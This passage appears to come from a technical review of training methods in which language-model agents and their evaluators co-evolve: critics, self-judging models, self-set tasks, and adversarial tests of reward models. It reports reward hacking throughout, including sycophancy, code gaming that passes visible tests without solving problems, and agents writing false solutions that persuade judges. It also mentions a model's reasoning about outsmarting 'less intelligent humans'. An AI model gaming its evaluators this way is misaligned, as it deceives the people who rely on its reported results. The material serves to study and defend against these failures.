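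$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + \eta}{1 - s_r + \eta}, \qquad \eta = 0.1$$

A critique that raises a score from 0.1 to 0.2 earns a reward of 0.11, while one that raises it from 0.9 to 1.0 earns 0.69. Li and colleagues chose this formula to encourage critiques of small remaining flaws. GRPO removes part of this effect because all eight critiques concern the same first attempt, so that attempt's score, $s_o$, adds the same amount to each reward and cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group average. Within the group, the logarithm still gives extra weight to differences near a full score. Replacing the logarithmic reward with the plain difference $s_r - s_o$ lowered the 4-billion-parameter agent's score from 90.0 to 86.7 on a shopping task and from 82.9 to 78.6 on simulated science experiments.

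The main ablation freezes the critique model and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. The table gives the results for the same agent, Qwen3-4B.

| Method | WebShop (shopping) | ALFWorld (household tasks) | SciWorld (experiments) | DeepSearch (research questions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without critiques | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| ECHO, frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
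| ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

The average was slightly worse with a frozen critic than with no critic, mainly because of SciWorld. A 7-billion-parameter agent showed the same pattern, averaging 74.1 without critiques, 73.0 with a frozen critic and 79.0 with the full method. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent follows outdated advice too closely.

Other measurements in the paper support the idea that advice can go out of date. The causes of failed attempts changed over training, and the critiques changed with them. On WebShop, general advice fell from 62% of critiques to 9%, while precise corrections rose from 13% to 42%. The frozen critic did well on WebShop early in training but fell behind later. Because a critic frozen for the whole run never learns the task, it could have fallen behind from lack of training as well as from outdated advice. Training the critic for half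 the run and then freezing it would separate the two effects.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a second attempt would have been just as good without a critique. Late in training on WebShop, critiques raised the score of the second attempt by 7.5 points on average, compared with 0.2 points for trying again without one. The full method took 11% to 25% more time than ordinary GRPO.

The critique model cannot inflate the agent's reward by misjudging an attempt, because the score comes from the environment. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the score is flawed, the critique model may learn to give advice that exploits the flaws, and the agent will follow it.

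### Critics fitted to one actor

Tasks such as creative writing have no fixed rule that could serve this purpose. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) use a 120-billion-parameter language model as a fixed judge. They reward critiques according to whether the current actor can use them. They found that larger critics wrote critiques that looked better in isolation but brought little extra improvement when the same actor revised its work, while larger actors gained much more from the same critiques.

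For each draft, an 8-billion-parameter critic writes four critiques, and the actor revises the draft once for each. The judge reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision. It checks whether the critique identifies a real weakness, the actor followed it, the targeted aspect improved and the result remains faithful to the instruction. Its final score, from 1 to 10, trains the critic through GRPO. The actor trains by DPO to prefer a revision over its draft when a judge that has not read the critique also prefers the revision. The two updates alternate for three rounds.

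Repeated updates to the actor and critic raised the actor's WritingBench score from 72.3 to 76.7. Using a critic trained once for the original actor raised it to 76.0, and using an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic raised it to 75.4. The gain of about 0.8 points from repeated updates could come from the critic's adaptation or from the actor's training on revisions by newer versions of itself. Running three rounds with an unchanged critic would show how much the critic's adaptation contributes. In a small blind test, human raters preferred the repeated version on 36 prompts and the single-stage version on 5, with 8 ties.

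Another experiment gives more direct evidence that critics should fit their actor. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of the same critic, each for a different actor, and used each copy to train the 8-billion-parameter actor. That actor scored 76.0 with the copy trained for it, compared with 75.1 and 74.6 with the copies trained for two smaller actors. The content of the critique mattered too. Before the actor was trained, a critique written for its draft improved the draft by 2.8 points, while a critique written for a different draft improved it by only 0.6, less than revision without a critique.

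The fixed judge is the weak point because the actor and critic can both learn to fit its preferences. Kim and colleagues had a model from another company rescore 800 revisions, and it agreed with the original judge on the best critique for 89.5% of prompts. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one judge explains the results, but the two language models may share biases.

### Stale and captured evaluators

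The designs differ most in what keeps the learning evaluator tied to the intended objective.

| Design | Part that learns to evaluate | What ties it to the intended objective | How that tie can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | discriminator | recordings of an expert | the recordings contain mistakes or leave gaps |
| Cooper | reward model | known answers, compared by Math-Verify | a right answer may rest on unsound reasoning |
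| Mutual-Taught | reward model | its original training, and the assumption that newer answers are better | the agent and reward model learn the same error |
| ECHO | critique model | the environment's fixed score | the score rewards the wrong thing |
| Actor-conditioned critics | critique model | a fixed judge model | the actor and critic learn to exploit the judge |

An evaluator is stale if the agent now produces outputs that the evaluator's training did not prepare it for. It is captured if it has kept up with the agent but learned to reward the agent's mistakes. Cooper's frozen reward model was stale, and updates based on known answers prevented the collapse. More frequent updates would not help a captured evaluator, because their labels would contain the same mistakes.

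Staleness can turn into capture when an outdated evaluator's mistakes enter its successor's training data. In the fourth iteration of Mutual-Taught, the reward model preferred an agent that had become worse by GPT-4's judgment. If training had continued, that agent's answers would have entered the next reward model's training data with the label "better". Separating agent and evaluator does not prevent this, and designs such as SPARK, which use the same weights for both, lack even that separation.

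An evaluator trained alongside an agent can fail because its updates don't keep up with the agent or because they introduce errors. The two failures look alike during training, since in both cases the reward stays high while true performance falls. To tell them apart, engineers can collect independent labels for the agent's latest outputs and compare the current evaluator with an earlier version. If both versions make the same errors, the updates have failed to keep up. If the earlier version judged those outputs correctly and the current one does not, the updates introduced the error. Adversarial training of reward models can find harder cases, but each case still needs a correct label. Developers can also keep some evaluators out of training so that the agent does not adapt to them.

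## One model that acts, judges and sets its own tasks

Most of the designs so far give the agent and its evaluator separate weights, so they affect each other only through the agent's answers and the evaluator's scores. Some newer methods use one language model for both jobs, which saves memory and removes the need for a separate reward model. Every update therefore changes both the agent and the evaluator.

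Let $\theta$ stand for the shared weights, so that the model both writes the answer $y$ and gives it the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The gradient of the expected score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

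The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which favours answers that the model scores highly. The second raises the scores of answers the model already writes, so a model that followed it could get more reward by scoring more leniently, without improving its answers. Training programs normally leave this part out by treating each score as a fixed number, but the judge still changes because it shares parameters with the policy. A policy step of size $\alpha$ in direction $g$ shifts the score of any answer by about $\alpha\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta \cdot g$, and the new score is not guaranteed to be more accurate than the old one.

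### Self-rewarding models and SPARK

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had one model write answers and judge them, aiming to improve both abilities over repeated rounds. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls this the first widely noticed, genuinely recursive training loop. It also describes the characteristic weakness of such loops, that a generator and an evaluator with the same weights tend to make the same errors. In one study it cites, Tan and colleagues found that rewards tied to a model's confidence are too high when the model is confidently wrong.

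*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this danger by using questions with known answers. The model writes a group of answers to each question, a rule marks each one right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer, and GRPO trains the model on the marks. SPARK then reuses the answers, which most methods would discard, in three kinds of exercise for the same model: deciding whether an answer is correct, choosing the better of two, and repairing a wrong one. The marks supply the labels, so the exercises need no human preference data.

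Liu and colleagues report that SPARK raised the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text by 9.7 points on seven reasoning benchmarks and 12.1 points on two judging benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO accounts for much of this improvement. Compared with the same model trained with GRPO on solving alone, SPARK scored 3.6 points higher on reasoning and 4.1 points higher on judging.

| Training | Average on solving | Average on judging |
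|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| GRPO on solving only | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| GRPO on judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| GRPO on both | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 |

The middle rows show the effect of shared weights directly, since training on either solving or judging improved the other. The benefit to judging was mostly in mathematics. Training on solving alone raised the score on the mathematical part of one judging benchmark from 35.5 to 62.1, while the other three judging scores rose by less than 4 points each. A model that has learned to solve a problem can probably check an answer by solving the problem again, which helps little with judging other kinds of text.

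Liu and colleagues describe a loop in which more accurate judging leads to better policy gradients. During training, however, the known answers set the policy's reward, so better judging can improve the policy only through the shared weights. After training, the model uses its judging more directly, by checking its own answer and trying again until it accepts one. If it cannot recognise a mistake, it will accept the wrong answer and stop too early.

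### An agent that grades its own steps

The method called Self-Guide does put the model's own verdicts into its reward. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, designed it for long tasks where the environment gives a score only at the end. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress and labels it positive, neutral or negative. It reads this assessment when it chooses the action. The label also earns an internal reward $r_t$ of $+0.1$, 0 or $-0.1$, so the total reward for an attempt is

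$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \lambda \sum_t r_t$$

A completed task typically earns 1 point from the environment. With $\lambda = 1$, an agent that fails a shopping task after the maximum of 15 steps but praises itself at every step collects 1.5 points, while one that succeeds in four steps with the same praise per step collects 1.4. Training on this reward from the start could therefore teach the agent to prolong tasks and praise itself.

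Wang and colleagues avoid this by changing $\lambda$ over the 100 training steps. It stays at zero until step 40 while the agent learns to write useful assessments, rises to 1 by step 50, and falls back towards zero between steps 70 and 80. The environment's score remains in the reward throughout. The table gives success rates averaged from the individual results for household tasks, science experiments and online shopping.

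| Agent | GRPO | GRPO with written assessments | Assessments also used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1% | 59.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.6% | 77.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1% | 80.4% | 83.7% |

Having the agent write and read assessments produced between 60% and 75% of the improvement, even before the assessments counted towards its reward. On the shopping task, the smallest agent succeeded 49.2% of the time with assessments alone and 56.3% with the full reward schedule. Success depended heavily on the timing of the internal reward, falling to 39.7% when the reward was at full strength from the first step and to 53.2% when it was never reduced at the end.

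Wang and colleagues also tried preparing the judge in advance by training the 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate assessments from a 32-billion-parameter model. Using the imitated assessments as a reward made later training unstable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the assessments being suited to a fixed set of old attempts rather than the agent's current ones. The same problem made ECHO's frozen critic less useful.

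### Drift in a small code model

SPARK's recipe did not transfer well to programming when Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) applied it to a 3-billion-parameter model in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*. They froze the original weights and trained an adapter, a set of added weights that made up about 1% of the total. One run used GRPO with unit tests as the reward. The other did the same but also reused the resulting programs as exercises and trained the same adapter on them. Both runs used 311 short Python problems for training. The main test was HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems. The original model solved 79.6% of these at the first attempt.

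| Measure | Tests only, iteration 5 | With exercises, iteration 5 | With exercises, iteration 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pass rate | 67.2% | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| HumanEval, first attempt | 79.6% | 77.1% | 77.4% |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 | 0.0957 |
| Trained tokens per sequence | about 180 | 95 | 86 |

At iteration 5, the model trained with exercises had moved about 34 times as far from the original, measured by KL divergence, despite a stronger KL penalty. Its programs also shrank from 185 tokens at the first iteration to 86 at the sixth. Batjargal and Tomuro call this single-adapter drift. They suggest that exercises whose answers don't look like ordinary solutions pulled the shared weights away from the model's usual way of writing code.

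The training pass rate did not reflect this. It peaked in the last iteration, while the HumanEval score was still below its starting level. The peak also does not show that the exercises helped the model learn the training problems, because the tests-only run had the higher pass rate at iteration 5 and a server failure stopped it before it completed its sixth iteration.

The drop on HumanEval is weak evidence on its own, because it is about four problems in a single run. The differences in divergence and length are much larger, but they have several possible causes. The run with exercises made more updates, and no control run had the same number. Repairing programs also carried twenty times the weight of comparing them, and the model did no exercises in judging one program at a time. When the model had no successful program to learn a repair from, it copied the problem's reference solution.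 The study is therefore better evidence about training one adapter on mismatched kinds of text than about a model corrupting its own judgment. It covers one small model and one main mixture of exercises, with one random seed.

Batjargal and Tomuro propose giving the agent and the evaluator separate adapters on the same frozen model. This would stop an update to one from directly changing the other, though both would keep the original model's blind spots.

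### Higher reward with less accuracy

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a model's verdict as the whole reward. The evaluator reads a problem and a proposed solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives to "Yes", so raising that probability from 50% to 90% adds 0.59. In the main experiment, the current agent was its own evaluator and had no access to the true answer.

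This worked very well at first. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from about 30% accuracy to over 90%. Its learning curve stayed close to that of a model trained on known answers. Some of the early gain may have come from learning to put the final answer in a box, because the scoring program could read only boxed answers.

Rentschler and Roberts then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, and it eventually fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with unsupported claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or many repetitions of the same final answer. The agent had learned to write wrong solutions that led the evaluator to output "Yes".

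The judge's acceptance rate can rise while the agent's accuracy falls. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, for a total of 78. If the agent then learns a phrase that makes the judge accept 95% of answers, whether right or wrong, the total rises to 95 even if only 60 answers are now correct. The agent and the judge now agree more often because the judge can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones.

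This failure can occur without shared weights. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two frozen evaluators from other model families. Rentschler and Roberts also tried averaging the verdicts of the agent and three frozen models, which made the reward smoother but did not prevent the late collapse. The agent learned to produce forms of false reasoning that most of the panel accepted.

Rentschler and Roberts found that it helped to give the evaluator the correct answers to a random share of the training problems before its verdict. Accuracy stayed stable during the extended training when they provided answers to 10% of problems, and declined slightly but did not collapse when they provided only 1%.

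They suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. Another explanation lies in the reward, since no part of the training rewards the evaluator for judging accurately. The agent does not know which problems come with an answer, so it cannot limit its empty assurances to those without one. Suppose an evaluator that sees the answer gives "Yes" a probability of 95% for a correct solution and 0.1% for a wrong one. The difference in reward is $\ln(0.95/0.001) = 6.9$, which is still 0.07 per problem when averaged over a training set with answers on 1% of problems. Training compares each reward with the group's average, so once every solution to the problems without answers persuades the evaluator equally, the direction of learning depends on the few problems with answers.

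Training an agent to reach known answers can still produce unsound reasoning. In another test, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the agent's instructions during training, then replaced it with a random one afterwards. Agents trained to reach the known answer, or trained on the question about correctness, usually justified whatever answer they were given. An agent trained on a question about whether the solution followed logically from the problem was still correct over 80% of the time.

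An optimiser can learn to exploit a judge's preferences even when neither model's weights change. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system in which one language model rewrote the instructions for another that reviewed contracts. A language-model judge compared the reviewer's explanations with those of human experts. The optimiser identified terms that the judge favoured and instructed the reviewer to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer was no more precise at finding defects. This single-author field report used small test sets and mostly single runs, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how common it is.

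### Rewarding a model for setting tasks

Some systems also train a model to invent the problems it practises on. The part of the model that writes the problems is called the proposer, and the part that answers them is called the solver. As in regret-based environment design, the aim is to find tasks the learner can still learn from.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both propose and solve coding puzzles. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the other two. In the simplest kind, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the correct output. Python also checks the solver's answer, so neither role can change what counts as correct.

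To score a puzzle, the system has the solver attempt it several times and calculates the share of attempts that succeed, $\bar r$. The proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer gets no reward for a puzzle that the solver always or never solves. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 if one succeeds and 0.5 if four do. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $q$, the expected reward is $(1-q) - (1-q)^n$. For eight attempts this is highest at $q = 0.26$, when the solver gets the puzzle wrong about three times out of four. Such puzzles are harder than the moderately difficult tasks that Zhao and colleagues say are rewarded most.

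Training on the puzzles improved performance on other tasks. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, with most of the gain in mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the two larger ones continued to improve.

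Training the proposer contributed little of this improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role of another 7-billion-parameter model and guided the proposer with instructions alone, the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell further, to 43.8, when the proposer could no longer see earlier puzzles, which it had been shown so that it would write different ones. Variety among the tasks therefore seems to have mattered more than training the proposer to judge difficulty.

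A fixed program that checks answers does not check the reasoning behind them. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a Llama model trained this way occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a passage about outsmarting machines and "less intelligent humans". They do not report how often this happened or whether the original model did the same, so the cause is unclear.

### When the correct answer is a majority vote

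Many questions have no program that can check an answer. R-Zero, another proposer-solver method from 2025, and others like it can instead sample several answers from the solver and treat the most common one as correct. The proposer then earns reward for questions that divide the solver. If $p$ is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer, one such reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = 1 - 2\,\big|p - \tfrac12\big|$$

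The reward is 1 for a question on which four of eight attempts agree, and 0 for one on which all eight agree. But the solver's answers can also disagree because a question is ambiguous or badly written, so this reward can't be used to tell a useful challenge from a question with no correct answer.

The vote is also a poor guide on questions the solver tends to get wrong. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the solver makes nine attempts. The majority is right 73% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Rewarding agreement with the vote therefore tends to push the solver towards the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second. In both cases the chance that two attempts agree starts at 52% and rises towards 100%, so the agreement rate can't be used to tell which answer the solver is moving towards.

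Training on votes can still raise accuracy overall. If 70% of questions are of the first kind and 30% of the second, accuracy starts at 54% and can rise to 70%. It stops there because every attempt at a question then gives the same answer, so all attempts earn the same reward. With many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with a smaller share of the votes if the solver's mistakes are scattered, but a mistake that the solver makes consistently will still win.

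A proposer can supply new questions once the solver's votes on the old ones all agree. But its reward favours questions where the vote is close, and close votes give the least reliable answers. Filtering can remove some bad questions, though a filter that relies on the same solver may also remove correct answers that the solver rarely finds.

The solver's score on these questions is a poor measure of progress because the questions keep changing. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, alternates five updates of the proposer with ten of the solver. The solver's training accuracy drops sharply whenever it gets a new set of harder questions. If the solver improves at the same pace as the proposer, its score could stay flat, so measuring its improvement requires a fixed outside test.

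On such tests, some later systems have continued to improve for several rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to models that interpret images. Its 8-billion-parameter solver's score in visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three iterations, and the average over its benchmarks was still rising at the fifth. *J-Zero* (2026) brings the judge into the same loop as the proposer and solver. This could extend self-generated tasks to questions without checkable answers, but all three roles could also converge on the same mistake.

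According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, such loops need both control over which tasks enter training and a reward tied to something outside the model to keep improving. Proposers tend to settle on a narrow range of problems that satisfy their reward, which leaves the solver with little new to learn. Choi and colleagues, whose work Batjargal and Tomuro cite, saw a related failure in a system that created and repaired its own programming bugs. It became better at repairing those bugs but worse at repairing bugs that people had written.

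Even a sound external check does not guarantee stability. The survey cites work by Lin in which code models trained on a correct pass-or-fail reward first improved and then collapsed, sometimes until they wrote almost no correct programs, despite penalties on how far training moved them. No one yet knows how much outside information a self-training loop needs. Rentschler and Roberts found that known answers on 1% of problems were nearly enough, but they tested this with one small model on grade-school mathematics, where a short training run brought it above 90% accuracy.

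## Adversarial tests of learned reward models

An agent usually finds its reward model's errors during training, when it has already begun to learn from them. Engineers can look for the errors earlier by training an opponent, a second language model that is rewarded for writing bad answers that score well. It is hard to tell which answers are bad, because a high-scoring answer may exploit an error or may simply be good, and paying people to judge every one would cost too much.

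Some methods avoid the problem by starting from an answer of known quality. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the reward model scores each step of a solution, and an opponent corrupts correct steps. The right label for a corrupted step is "incorrect", as long as the corruption introduced an error. Open-ended answers seldom have a correct version to corrupt, so the opponent needs another sign that a score is wrong.

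### Adv-RM and the second opinion

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to provide that sign. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy to write answers that the target model $R_1$ scores highly and the second model $R_2$ scores low. After rescaling both models' scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they give the policy the reward

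$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the initial model's answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is a penalty for answers that the target scores at or below that average. The table gives an invented example with $T = 0$, $\lambda = 10$ and $C = 25$.

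| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Difference | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| Fluent but full of irrelevant text | 0.8 | −2.0 | 2.8 | 20.8 |
| Plain nonsense | −0.5 | −3.0 | 2.5 | −25.5 |

If the adversary were rewarded for the plain difference between the two models' scores, it would learn to write excellent answers that both models score highly but not equally. The large weight on the second model's score prevents this. In one test, 92.9% of attacks succeeded with the full method, 16.4% with equal weights on the two models, and none with the threshold removed.

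Bukharin and colleagues then keep only the answers that pass the threshold and cause far more disagreement than ordinary answers. They pair each with an ordinary answer that the target rates above average, label the ordinary one as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data. They then train a new reward model from scratch on the combined data and attack it with a new adversary. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

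Nobody checks these labels by hand. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement can replace human judgment by comparing it with the scores of a gold reward model. The correlation was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the adversary's answers. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a bad answer when it is extreme, but almost useless when it is mild. This is also an argument against subtracting disagreement from the reward throughout training, as some ensembles do.

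### How often the attacks worked

In the experiments with a gold model, an attack met the strict criterion for success if the target reward model scored the answer above the initial model's average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below. Bukharin and colleagues made four attempts at each of 128 held-out prompts and kept the one with the most disagreement. This attack succeeded on all 128 prompts, while swapping words for synonyms never succeeded. An agent trained in the ordinary way for three times the best number of steps produced an answer that met this criterion for only 1.3% of prompts, so ordinary training is a slow way to find these errors.

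They also attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. Here an attack succeeded if the reward model preferred one answer of a pair and an independent judge preferred the other.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

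The human figures come from four annotators and about 50 samples per method, so they have margins of error of several percentage points. The middle row matters most for automating such tests, because a language-model judge found a 24% success rate where people found 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the judges may misjudge the same answers as the reward models. The errors involved repetition, irrelevant text and faulty formatting. They differed between target models, and attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a fixed list of known exploits would not be an adequate test.

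Retraining the reward model on the adversary's answers mainly delayed overoptimisation. With real preference data, agents trained on the retrained model stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as agents trained on an ordinary reward model. In the experiments with a gold model, the highest score an agent reached rose only slightly. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown most of the benefit. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the final agent worse, perhaps because the examples resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

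### A hacker and an auditor

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) freezes the reward model and trains a separate small network, the auditor, to detect reward hacking. A hacker policy learns to exploit the reward model. The auditor, which has 25 to 50 million parameters, takes as input the reward model's internal activations just before they become a single score, and estimates the probability $A$ that the answer got its score without exploiting the reward model.

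The auditor needs examples of both kinds. Its honest examples are answers that people preferred in the original data, which the researchers also check against a ground-truth measure for the task. For the exploits, they rank the hacker's answers by

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

Here $G$ is the amount by which the hacker's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. $C$ (unrelated to the penalty in Adv-RM) is the cosine similarity, in activation space, between the step from the rejected to the preferred answer and the step from the rejected to the hacker's answer. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the hacker's 4, so $G = 2$. If the hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred answer does, with $C = 0.9$, then $S$ is only 0.2. With $C = 0.1$, $S$ is 1.8, and the hacker's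 answer is likely to become a training example of an exploit. An answer that is excellent in an unfamiliar way could also be treated as an exploit.

The hacker maximises $R + 0.5\log A$, minus a KL penalty. An answer that lowers the auditor's estimate $A$ from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces this objective by about 1.1 points, so the hacker learns to find exploits that the auditor misses. To keep either side from dominating, the hacker trains against a slowly updated copy of the auditor, much like a critic's target network. After a warm-up period, the auditor learns only while the hacker is deceiving it, and a store of old exploits keeps it from forgetting them.

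An ordinary agent then trains with PPO on a gated reward:

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

Beigi and colleagues compared 500 honest and 500 exploitative answers with high scores. The reward model's averages for the two groups were almost the same, 0.91 and 0.89, but the auditor's were 0.89 and 0.21. If the reward model's score is multiplied by the auditor's score raised to the power $\gamma = 2$, two answers with these average values would earn 0.72 and 0.04. The formula works only if the reward model's scores are positive, because multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 would raise it.

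### Results on flattery, length and code

Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploit on three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured sycophancy as the rate at which an agent gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. They tested length bias on summaries, measuring quality by overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L). Code gaming meant passing the visible tests without solving the problem. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

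| Measure | Before RL | PPO | Adv-RM | Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| ROUGE-L | 22.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Held-out tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

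The other baselines were a stronger KL penalty, an ensemble and two redesigned reward models. None suppressed exploits as well as the auditor did. Plain PPO remained slightly more helpful.

The column for retraining is the most informative, because retraining uses the same hacker's answers without the auditor. The auditor's remaining advantage more likely comes from its information than from checking throughout training. It reads thousands of activations, whereas the agent's reward is a single number, and ground-truth measures helped to choose the auditor's honest examples. Beigi and colleagues credit the continued checking, and call retraining a one-time fix that the agent can get around. But the auditor is also frozen while the agent trains, so both defences are equally fixed.

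Beigi and colleagues tested whether the auditor had learned only the direction $C$ that helped to select its examples. In their test set, honest answers point the "wrong" way along $C$ and exploits point the "right" way. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random honest answer above a random exploit, where 0.5 is chance. The auditor's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, while the AUC of a detector using $C$ alone fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

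This is a good reply, but the detection figures for sycophancy are inconsistent. The paper reports that the auditor misclassified 6.8% of one class and 8.6% of the other. Any detector with those error rates has an AUC of at least $0.932 \times 0.914 = 0.85$, but the reported AUC is 0.82. The two results must come from different test sets, and the reported AUC is the safer guide to how well the auditor works.

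### Exploits and defences that transfer

Training a hacker only to game code also raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training an agent to exploit one weakness can therefore make it worse in other ways too, which is a reason to keep such hackers separate from any model that people will use.

Detection transferred less evenly. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length recognised the other kind with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from code gaming reached only 0.55 to 0.62, which is close to chance. An auditor trained on sycophancy still lowered code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. Detection may explain little of this reduction, because the gate shrinks every reward to some extent, and smaller rewards make the KL penalty relatively stronger. A KL penalty alone lowered code gaming to 47.9% on Llama-2-7B, which had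 started from nearly the same rate.

This method does not train the reward model, which keeps giving exploits high scores. If engineers remove the auditor, the agent can benefit from those exploits again. Retraining the reward model would change the activations that the auditor uses, so the auditor would probably need retraining too. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits frozen reward models whose internals the developer can inspect.

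### Edits that should never raise a score

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, get their labels from pairs of texts that people have already ranked. To attack a reward model, they edit the rejected answer, and the attack succeeds if the edited version scores higher than the chosen answer. The same test works for search engines, where an irrelevant passage should not outrank a relevant one, so they study reward models together with two kinds of search model. The test assumes that the edits do not improve the text, which is less certain when a language model proposes plausible replacement words.

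Most of their training methods add a penalty whenever an edited text $\tilde y$ scores higher than the original $y$:

$$\max\big(0,\ r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

If an edit raises a score from 1.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25, and if it lowers the score, there is no penalty. Another method shifts the numerical representations of the words slightly in the direction that most increases the training loss. The table compares a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained in the ordinary way with one trained with a combination of these methods at medium strength. In the average number of edits, a failed attack is counted as 512, the maximum allowed.

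| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled characters and words | 93.3% (98 edits) | 62.7% (276 edits) |
| Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3% (94 edits) | 64.7% (272 edits) |
| Plausible word replacements | 99.3% (49 edits) | 97.0% (83 edits) |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

Training made the attacks harder but rarely stopped them. Larger models were not consistently harder to attack either. Among three public reward models from one family, scrambling succeeded 86% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% against the 3-billion-parameter model and 84% against the 8-billion-parameter model.

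Agents trained with the more robust reward models were also somewhat better. A language-model judge preferred the agent trained with the medium-strength 8-billion-parameter model in 46.3% of comparisons and the agent trained with the ordinary one in 42.6%; the rest were ties. The new agents also stayed closer to the reference model.

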